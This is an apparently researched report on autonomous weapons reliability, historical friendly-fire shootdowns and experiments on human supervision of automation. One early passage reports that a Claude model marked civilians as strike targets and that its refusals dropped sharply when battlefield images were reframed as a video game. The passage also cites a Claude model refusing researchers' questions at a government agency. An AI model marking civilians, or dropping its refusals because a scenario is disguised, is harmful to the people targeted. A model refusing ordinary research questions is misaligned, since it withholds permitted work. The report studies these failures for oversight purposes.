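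On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He added that he had offered to work with the department on improving reliability and that it had not accepted.

Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written on social media that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026). He also said that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations and troops (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. These statements concern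 who should decide, and none of them contradicts Amodei's claim about what the models can do.

The department also made a reliability argument. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that officials feared deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court found this concern reasonable and upheld the exclusion of Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the district court, that agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The district court had ruled for Anthropic in August under a different law. The company has asked for a rehearing of the appeals case, which the Civil Rights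 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

Anthropic mainly worries that the model will pick the wrong target, while the Pentagon mainly worries that it will stop working. Vals AI's results partly support both concerns. Opus 5.5 marked civilians, and in one series it also stopped after seeing the casualties, writing that it would not go on confirming targets before strikes on people. When the researchers made the images look like a video game, its refusal rate in one test fell from about 90 percent to about 20 percent. A commander could not depend on a model whose refusal rate varies so much with how the images look.

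Reducing one kind of failure may increase the other, since a model that refuses less often has more chances to mark a civilian as a target. Buyers would need both failure rates for the version they intend to use. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have published either rate for the government's version of Claude.

### Simulation, proof and narrow use

Simulation could avoid the cost of 30,000 real flights, because a computer can run that many overnight. It can also concentrate on dangerous conditions. Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained simulated traffic to create hazards for a self-driving car, then corrected the results for how rare those hazards are on real roads. In their 2023 study, this reduced the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

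However, a million simulated runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is low in the simulated world. If the programmers do not know that one radar can create a false track on another, their simulator will not include this fault, and running it longer will not reveal it. Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of real flights, including flights in conditions that its programmers did not use to build it. Each accurate prediction gives some reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but less reason to trust it in very different ones.

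In formal verification, engineers state mathematically what a program must do and prove that it does so for every input the statement covers, rather than testing a sample of inputs. In one DARPA programme, engineers rebuilt the software of an uncrewed Boeing helicopter around a small operating-system core verified this way. They then gave hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer, and the hackers could not break out of it to interfere with the flight.

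Proof can also work for neural networks when people can define the right answer. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly when a network must advise a sharp right turn and prove that it always does. Nobody can specify in the same way which of all possible camera images contain an ambulance. An army could hope to prove that a weapon never fires outside a boundary on the map, provided its position readings are right, but it could not prove that the weapon attacks only tanks inside that boundary.

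The remaining option is to make the war more like the test by restricting where the weapon operates. Scharre suggests that autonomous weapons could already be used lawfully in some settings without civilians, such as under the sea, if their owners limit them tightly in time and space. Narrow use also means that the weapon meets fewer friendly objects. If it has completed 30,000 representative trials without a failure and meets only 200 friendly objects in a war, it has at most about a 2 percent chance of attacking any of them, at the 95 percent confidence level, which is a standard an army could realistically meet.

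The restriction has to hold throughout the war, though. Commanders under pressure may send the weapon somewhere new, and the enemy may move the fighting to a place that suits them better. If the army uses the weapon outside the tested conditions, the 2 percent figure no longer applies.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Testing the developers' predictions would do more to settle whether failures can be foreseen than running more clean trials in familiar conditions, which would help little. Before an exercise, the developers would write down every condition in which they expect the weapon to fail, and how often. An independent team would then test the weapon in conditions the developers had not seen, with opponents free to deceive it and ordinary crews at the controls.

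Perrow's followers would have strong evidence if serious failures kept appearing outside the developers' list, even for weapons from careful organisations, while the defenders of engineering would have it if nearly all the failures were on the list. The number of different conditions tested would matter more than the number of flights. To show that fewer than 1 percent of new kinds of conditions cause an unforeseen failure, the team would need to test about 300 kinds without seeing one. To show that fewer than 10 percent do, it would need about 30, which a large exercise programme could manage over a few years.

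Testing whether machines err less often than people requires crews and machines to face the same encounters. If crews wrongly attack 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 and machines 1 in 2,000, crews and machines would each need to face about 47,000 encounters for a trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Simulators could supply most of these encounters if crews performed the same in them as in live exercises.

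Armed forces could add evidence from real operations by recording how many friendly and civilian objects each weapon encountered and correctly left alone, and which version of its software it was running. American law already requires the defence secretary to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could require these counts in the same report, in a classified annex if necessary.

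## What operators understood during real failures

Armed forces publish almost nothing about cases where their weapons correctly held fire on friendly aircraft, but they do investigate when they shoot one down. A few of these inquiries are detailed enough for readers to compare what the machine displayed with what its crew believed, and to consider whether the crew had time to notice the difference.

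### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado fighter-bomber, killing its pilot and navigator. The Royal Air Force puts the loss at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait, which was 11:48 p.m. on 22 March in Greenwich Mean Time, so accounts that give either date are correct.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power. The cockpit instruments may not have shown the fault. Ground staff had checked the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked its switches in flight. Investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission.

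The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic and could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could send aircraft an encrypted challenge but lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted one that coalition aircraft also used.

When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars as the HARM does. Those criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, including many that Iraq was not known to have. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the encrypted challenge, received no answer and fired.

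The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

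A British press report preserved in the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced, while the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained. Both can be true, because the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Scott McCarthy, who analysed the case with Leveson's methods in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the crew also had no second way to identify the aircraft. A more experienced crew might have waited longer, but they would still have had only the symbol and the lack of a reply to judge by.

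### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes how this precaution failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped the Army study both shootdowns.

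Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. Most accounts date his death to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's user-edited entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives the time as 12:45 a.m. local time on 3 April, when it was still 2 April in Greenwich and Washington.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises CENTCOM's account of what happened next. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected what seemed to be the same missile, and its crew concluded that they were the target. Each report made people at the other stations more confident in their own.

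The officer directing the battle then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. With a target already selected, only standby prevented a launch, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. Two interceptors took off and killed White.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, adds details from unnamed sources. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Seconds later the screen showed a destroyed missile, and the crew were euphoric.

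About 100 miles to the south, another crew nearly shot down White's flight leader. The second F/A-18 appeared on their screen as an unknown aircraft and then as a ballistic missile, and they had orders to launch. They were further from the apparent threat, so they had time to examine the flight data, and they held their fire. According to Riggs' sources, the screen of the battery that had shot down White showed fifteen missiles at once the next day. These were probably friendly aircraft. The battery's officers had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the symbols and did not fire.

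### What remains unexplained

The accounts disagree about whether the software mistook White's aircraft for a missile or displayed a missile where there was nothing. According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference created a false track, and the interceptor's seeker, searching for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 instead. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an aircraft that the system misclassified. So does CENTCOM's summary, which does not explain how anyone could have confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

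In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined the two versions. He suggested that batteries placed close together picked up one another's radar signals, and that their computers matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. He also suspected a fault in the interceptors' homing, because in both shootdowns they turned far from the path of the supposed target. Nobody has publicly confirmed either idea.

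It is also unclear whether anyone meant to fire at the supposed missile at that moment. The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same CENTCOM summary, in which the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the interceptors in flight, which Hawley considered hindsight. CENTCOM later announced that nobody would be disciplined.

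Better records might have answered these questions, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Riggs's news team had heard soldiers complain that the recorders often broke down. The Defense Science Board (2005) found there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents.

### What a missile symbol was worth

American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so 18 percent of their targets were wrong. Ding's *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, so it was not an error by Patriot's operators.

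Patriot crews could not have known before the war how few missiles Iraq would fire, and intelligence officers had warned them to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala. Nine missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have displayed nine real missiles and 41 false ones. Only 18 percent of the missile symbols that crews saw would then have represented real missiles.

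This proportion matters when a crew decides how much more evidence to ask for. In odds form, Bayes' rule states

odds of a real missile after the alarm = odds before it × *P*(alarm | missile) / *P*(alarm | aircraft)

In the example, the odds before the alarm are 9 to 41,000. Multiplying them by the ratio on the right, which is 1,000, gives odds of 9 to 41. A second, independent sensor that was wrong one time in 1,000 would raise them to about 220 to 1. But the second battery near Karbala may not have been independent of the first. If interference between radars produced the false track, both batteries could have reported it for the same reason, and the agreement that reassured their crews was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

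### Hawley's conclusions

Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. In 1992 he had written a working paper on automation in air defence, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley himself thinks specialists can predict only the kinds of errors that people and automated systems will make together, not how many there will be or when.

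He traces the problem to Patriot's origins. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991 and the Army became confident in it.

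The Army then reduced its crews' experience and shortened their training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley quotes an Army board of inquiry that considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

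Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. If the software proposes *w* wrong attacks and the crew reject a share *r* of them, *w*(1 − *r*) go ahead. If the crew reject none, a system that waits for human approval makes as many wrong attacks as one that doesn't.

The Tornado shootdown fits this description well. A person approved the shot, but had little to add to the software's classification. Patriot crews as a whole did better. They dismissed many false tracks before and during the invasion, and the crew 100 miles south of Karbala refused to fire at White's flight leader. Hawley's conclusion is therefore more accurate about some crews that had very little time than about every Patriot crew in Iraq.

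Hawley does not think better training would fully solve the problem. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who must watch a nearly autonomous system for hours and then take over within a minute. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, when a crew that checked everything would be overwhelmed.

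The study's recommendations led to one change that directly addressed the trap near Karbala. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to each engagement. With it, a crew can make launchers ready without also permitting them to fire.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put the take-off at 10:17 and the missile launch at 10:24. Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first considering the aircraft a possible threat and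 deciding to fire.

The ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data about the airliner, but the crew's reports shortly before the launch described a different aircraft.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian | Military, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
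| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

Investigators thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because an operator had pointed his equipment at the airport and not moved it as the airliner flew away. The altitude is harder to explain, because several people remembered hearing that the aircraft was descending. *Machine Failing* gives three possible explanations.

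Arkin's explanation is that the crew made the information fit the attack they expected, which the Navy called "scenario fulfillment". Another explanation is that a sailor read the column for distance instead of the one for altitude. The airliner was getting closer to the ship as it climbed, so a sailor who made that mistake would have thought it was descending.

The third possibility comes from the naval officer Kristen Dotterway, who reconstructed the incident in 1992. Vincennes had labelled the airliner as track 4474, and a nearby frigate, the Sides, had labelled it 4131. Aegis may have merged the two tracks and kept 4131. Its computer then gave the number 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on Vincennes asked about track 4474, the answer may have correctly described the American aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

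The crew had several chances to correct the mistake. Vincennes broadcast warnings, but the airliner's pilots did not answer, possibly because they did not realise the warnings were meant for them. A sailor looked through a list of scheduled flights and missed this one. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Comparing two altitude readings a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew had to make the comparison themselves during a gun battle, while the ship was turning so sharply that loose objects fell around them.

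The Sides had simpler equipment than the Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing and concluded that it was not a threat. This shows that people could identify the aircraft as harmless with the information available at sea that morning. It does not prove that his crew were better trained, because, unlike the Vincennes crew, they were not fighting gunboats at the time.

### Petrov's false alarm

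Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow, and the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Four more reports followed, and the computer rated their reliability as high. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

He told them it was a false alarm. In a 1999 interview with the journalist David Hoffman, he said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, since a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Staff who studied the satellites' images could not see a missile. Ground radars had not detected one either, though it was too early for them to confirm or rule out an attack.

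The computer was programmed to detect launches but not to assess whether an attack with five missiles made military sense. Petrov could compare the alarm with what he knew about nuclear strategy. Within about five minutes he decided it was false, but he put his confidence at only around 50 percent and had to wait for radar to confirm it. Investigators later found that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

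Petrov had advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. He was an engineer who knew the warning system well. A missile from the United States would take around half an hour to arrive, so he had some time to wait for a second kind of sensor. His system could not launch anything by itself, and his superiors would have made any decision to retaliate. Russian officials have since maintained that those superiors would have required confirmation from other sources, so it is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war.

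His reasoning could also have been wrong. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers expected hundreds of missiles might have fired five first, to destroy command posts. An operator who relies on context will sometimes reject a true alarm because the attack is unusual.

### Complexity, training, interface or procurement

Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 best. Several radars, an automatic mode and a precaution that made sense on its own combined in a way the officer in charge did not foresee. Commanders had introduced standby to prevent another shootdown, but it made it dangerous to give an ordinary order to get ready. A chain of small faults also led to the Tornado shootdown, including a dead transponder and missing codes and communications equipment.

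But some of these hazards were known. Ding notes that operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected this nor taught crews about it. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Complexity may explain why the faults arose, but not why people who had seen them failed to warn the crews.

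Better training would probably have helped in Iraq. A crew who had practised with false tracks might have checked the target's speed before making the launchers ready, or given the Tornado a few more seconds. The case for training is weaker for the Vincennes, because even a skilled operator could have asked about the wrong track number when nothing showed that it had changed. Ding therefore blames the display and the way the Navy bought it, and argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it reassigned a number.

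A better display might not have saved Flight 655. Matt Jaffe, who had wanted an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, acknowledges that his managers had some sound objections. Screen space was limited, more information might overload operators, and the shape of the radar beam could make the calculated rate unreliable. An indicator would have helped most if the crew were misreading correct numbers. If they were looking at the wrong aircraft, it would have correctly shown that other aircraft descending.

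Time and independent information separate the successful diagnoses from the failures more clearly than any of these explanations. Petrov could wait for ground radars. The southern Patriot crew had time to look at the flight data, and the crew of the Sides were not in a fight. The people who fired had between a few seconds and a few minutes, and what seemed to confirm their belief was mostly silence or another report that might contain the same error. Training and better displays can help a crew use limited time well, but the battery that shot down the Tornado might have needed a direct link to headquarters more than it needed training or better displays.

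These cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and people remember them because of how they ended. Shooting down an airliner leads to a public inquiry, but a crew that dismisses a false track may not even record it. Petrov's case became famous because he correctly dismissed a false alarm of a nuclear attack, while operators who wrongly dismissed less important alarms are mostly unknown.

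All three systems also relied mainly on rules that programmers had written. British investigators could check the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and see that the Tornado had met them. If the system had used a neural network, they might have known that it had misclassified the aircraft without being able to find out why, and a crew with one minute to decide would have been even less able to.

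### Records that could decide between the explanations

The Navy's investigation of the cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down an American fighter in December 2024, found that the crew assumed two systems were working: the network linking the ship to friendly aircraft and the system for identifying them. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the network had been down for about three hours that evening and that the identification system had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols where there should have been a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, and one accident cannot show how often crews in similar trouble recover.

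To find that out, armed forces would have to record every time a system labels a friendly or civilian object as hostile, including when the crew hold their fire. Each record would need to include what was on the screens, the system's mode and software version, the time available, the crew's experience, the checks they made and what they believed at each stage. The explanations predict different patterns in such records.

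| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Most wrong attacks come from new combinations of faults, and experienced crews do little better than others |
| Training | With the same software and the same time, crews who have practised with false alarms reject more of them |
| Interface | Errors cluster around particular displays and become rarer when designers change them |
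| Procurement | Testers or users had already reported most of the hazards, but developers had not fixed them |

Sometimes a fairly small number of cases is enough to show whether better training helps. Suppose ordinary crews reject 60 percent of false alarms and crews with better training reject 80 percent. About 80 false alarms for each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, provided the alarms were independent and equally difficult. Riggs reports that Patriot crews saw hundreds of false missile tracks around the time of the invasion. Many of these probably had the same cause, so they would count as fewer independent cases. Even so, with working recorders the Army might have been able to start this comparison in 2003.

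## What experiments show about supervising automation

Accident investigators study a crew whose weapon has failed, and they can rarely tell what other crews would have done. In an experiment, researchers choose the failure, put many people through it and time their responses. Experiments are less realistic, however, because most participants are students and nobody is in danger.

### Watching for rare events

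During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step a second, and the men had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

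Although a wrong attack is much more noticeable than the double step in Mackworth's test, the sign that would let a supervisor prevent it may be just as slight, such as one symbol among dozens changing from "unknown" to "hostile". Mackworth's men had a double step to find every two or three minutes, while a missile crew may go months without seeing its software make a dangerous mistake. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on machines that show their reasoning, calls it a conundrum that supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

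### Losing track of the situation

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had students make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Students who had only watched it decide took longer to make the next decisions themselves than students who had kept some control. Those who had only watched had seen much the same information but understood it less well.

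In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on supervising automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and correlated the ranks with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included conditions on both sides of this change, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

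That last figure has weak support, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the line appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin group ran both. One of them is Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Other results are more mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that their 30 participants recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out actions for them, but were more aware of the situation when the machine made the choices.

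A larger recent experiment supports the main finding. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students acted as air traffic controllers. For half of them, the software moved aircraft apart by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs converging at the same altitude, and the student decided whether they would come too close. The software missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students whose software normally moved the aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to fix the missed conflicts, but fixed about as many.

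The odds that a student would catch a missed conflict also fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that the student's workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. An earlier experiment by the same team found no effect of workload, so designers should not yet rely on these ratings to predict when an operator will miss something.

Of these studies, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) is the closest to weapons use. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulated targeting mission. They responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon than when the computer did everything. This result favours semi-autonomous operation, at least when one pilot has one weapon to release.

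### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Researchers have timed takeovers from automation most thoroughly in cars, usually in simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a warning. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace, and some took more than 20 seconds.

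Other researchers measured what drivers knew and how well they drove. Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed people short videos of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Natasha Merat and colleagues recorded how long drivers took to steer steadily again after automation switched off.

| What the researchers measured | Time |
|---|---|
| First response to a warning, average of 129 studies | 2.7 seconds |
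| Taking over at one's own pace, after reading | 3 to 21 seconds, with a median of 6 |
| Learning where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Judging how fast the other cars are moving | Still improving at 20 seconds |
| Steering steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds |

A driver can be holding the wheel long before they know how to respond. Having less time makes this worse. When Christian Gold and colleagues cut the warning of an obstacle from seven seconds to five, drivers acted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more.

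Pressing a weapon's halt button corresponds to a driver touching the wheel, and a crew that can safely do without the weapon needs only the first few seconds it takes to do that. For a crew that depends on the weapon for protection, the longer times in the table are the better guide.

Most of these times are also measured from a warning, so they leave out how long a person takes to notice a problem unprompted. A car can sound an alarm when it detects that the driver needs to take over, but a weapon that has misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile will give no warning of its error. Drivers on real roads do stop watching. Kahn and colleagues report that American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance system apparently played a part. In the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, the driver had ignored several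 alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to overlook problems that an automated aid fails to report, or to follow its instructions when they are wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both errors in a 1999 experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the events that mattered. Students with an aid caught only 59 percent of the events it failed to report. They also followed its instructions about 65 percent of the time when their instruments showed those instructions were wrong.

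Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, studied how people supervise automation using a simulator for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. In one experiment, participants had to choose which missile to redirect. Some compared the possible missiles themselves, while others received a single recommendation. The recommendation helped when it was right, but people who received a wrong one chose the wrong missile more often than those who had compared the options.

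In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested people planning missile strikes with the help of automation. Under time pressure, people used the automation more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

The largest experiment is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A fictional AI program or human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer, which they did in 23 percent of rounds. Trust in the AI seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and then fall with more. After advice from the AI, people who knew least about AI switched 20 percent of the time, those who knew somewhat more 25 percent, and those who knew most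 16 percent.

The advice was wrong at random in half the rounds, so it contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time, however accurate that participant was. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, the overall switching rate of 23 percent means they switched about 46 percent of the time when the advice contradicted them.

Some of that was reasonable, because participants identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds with no time limit. That is little better than chance, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024 are more worrying, because their participants had some skill. Participants looked at images of a simulated battlefield and decided whether to fire, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds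 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

### Cadets at West Point

In the most relevant recent study of how people check a machine's identifications, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets switched their answers in 14 percent of rounds and the public in 23 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, when contradicted, cadets switched about 28 percent of the time and the public about 46 percent.

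The researchers think military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the public, and someone who can identify an aircraft has less reason to ask. The two groups took the test three years apart, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public.

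Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was extensively tested as when told it was still in training. The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, because soldiers should trust a well-tested system more. But both kinds of adviser in this experiment were wrong half the time, so the description was no guide to accuracy. Evidence of testing can also mislead soldiers when an army uses a weapon somewhere it was never tested.

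### Supervising several drones

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle, a number they call fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, explains that the estimate depends on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form it is

*N* = *A* / *I*

where *I* is the time a person spends on one drone and *A* is the time from the start of that attention until the drone needs attention again. If each drone takes 10 seconds and can then manage alone for another 50, *A* is 60 seconds and one person can supervise six.

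This works only if the drones need help one at a time. If a shared flaw affects all six at once, the operator doesn't get to the last one for 50 seconds. Fan-out calculated from normal operation therefore overstates how many weapons a person can supervise during the kind of failure that matters most, unless one command can halt them all.

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel as they supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Performance and situation awareness were clearly worse with 16. But how many machines one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. In field exercises that Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 robots, and body sensors indicated overload only about 3 percent of the time. The commander gave orders to groups and did not check each robot's choice of target, so the exercises do not show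 that one person could catch a wrong attack among 100 weapons.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Small changes in swarm size from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but jumps of eight or more drones lowered it compared with seeing the same number twice. One participant said that going from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance".

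A supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones might have the same difficulty. But the experiment was small and tested eyesight and attention more than judgement. Software could easily report a missing drone, and Hunt and colleagues accept that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

Engineers are building systems faster than anyone is testing how well people can supervise them. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns one sentence into routes for up to five reconnaissance drones. The operator can catch a mistake by checking the routes before launch or the images afterwards, and a single mission may produce dozens of images. The tests had no human participants, and the paper calls every statement it makes about operators "a hypothesis".

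### Training with deliberate failures

The remedy with the clearest support is to let people see the machine fail before they depend on it. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who received some wrong advice in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. Even so, some participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so more checking did not guarantee catching the error.

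Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, recommend telling operators which situations the automation handles badly and then drilling them in those situations. They caution that trainees start to recognise a scenario after about three uses. Crews may also learn each staged fault as a routine, which won't help them with a new fault.

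When Hawley and colleagues wrote, an American officer could qualify to run a Patriot battery's console after about eight months of training. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40. These figures don't show that longer training prevents wrong attacks, because nobody has compared the crews in the same test.

### Displays, explanations and smaller workloads

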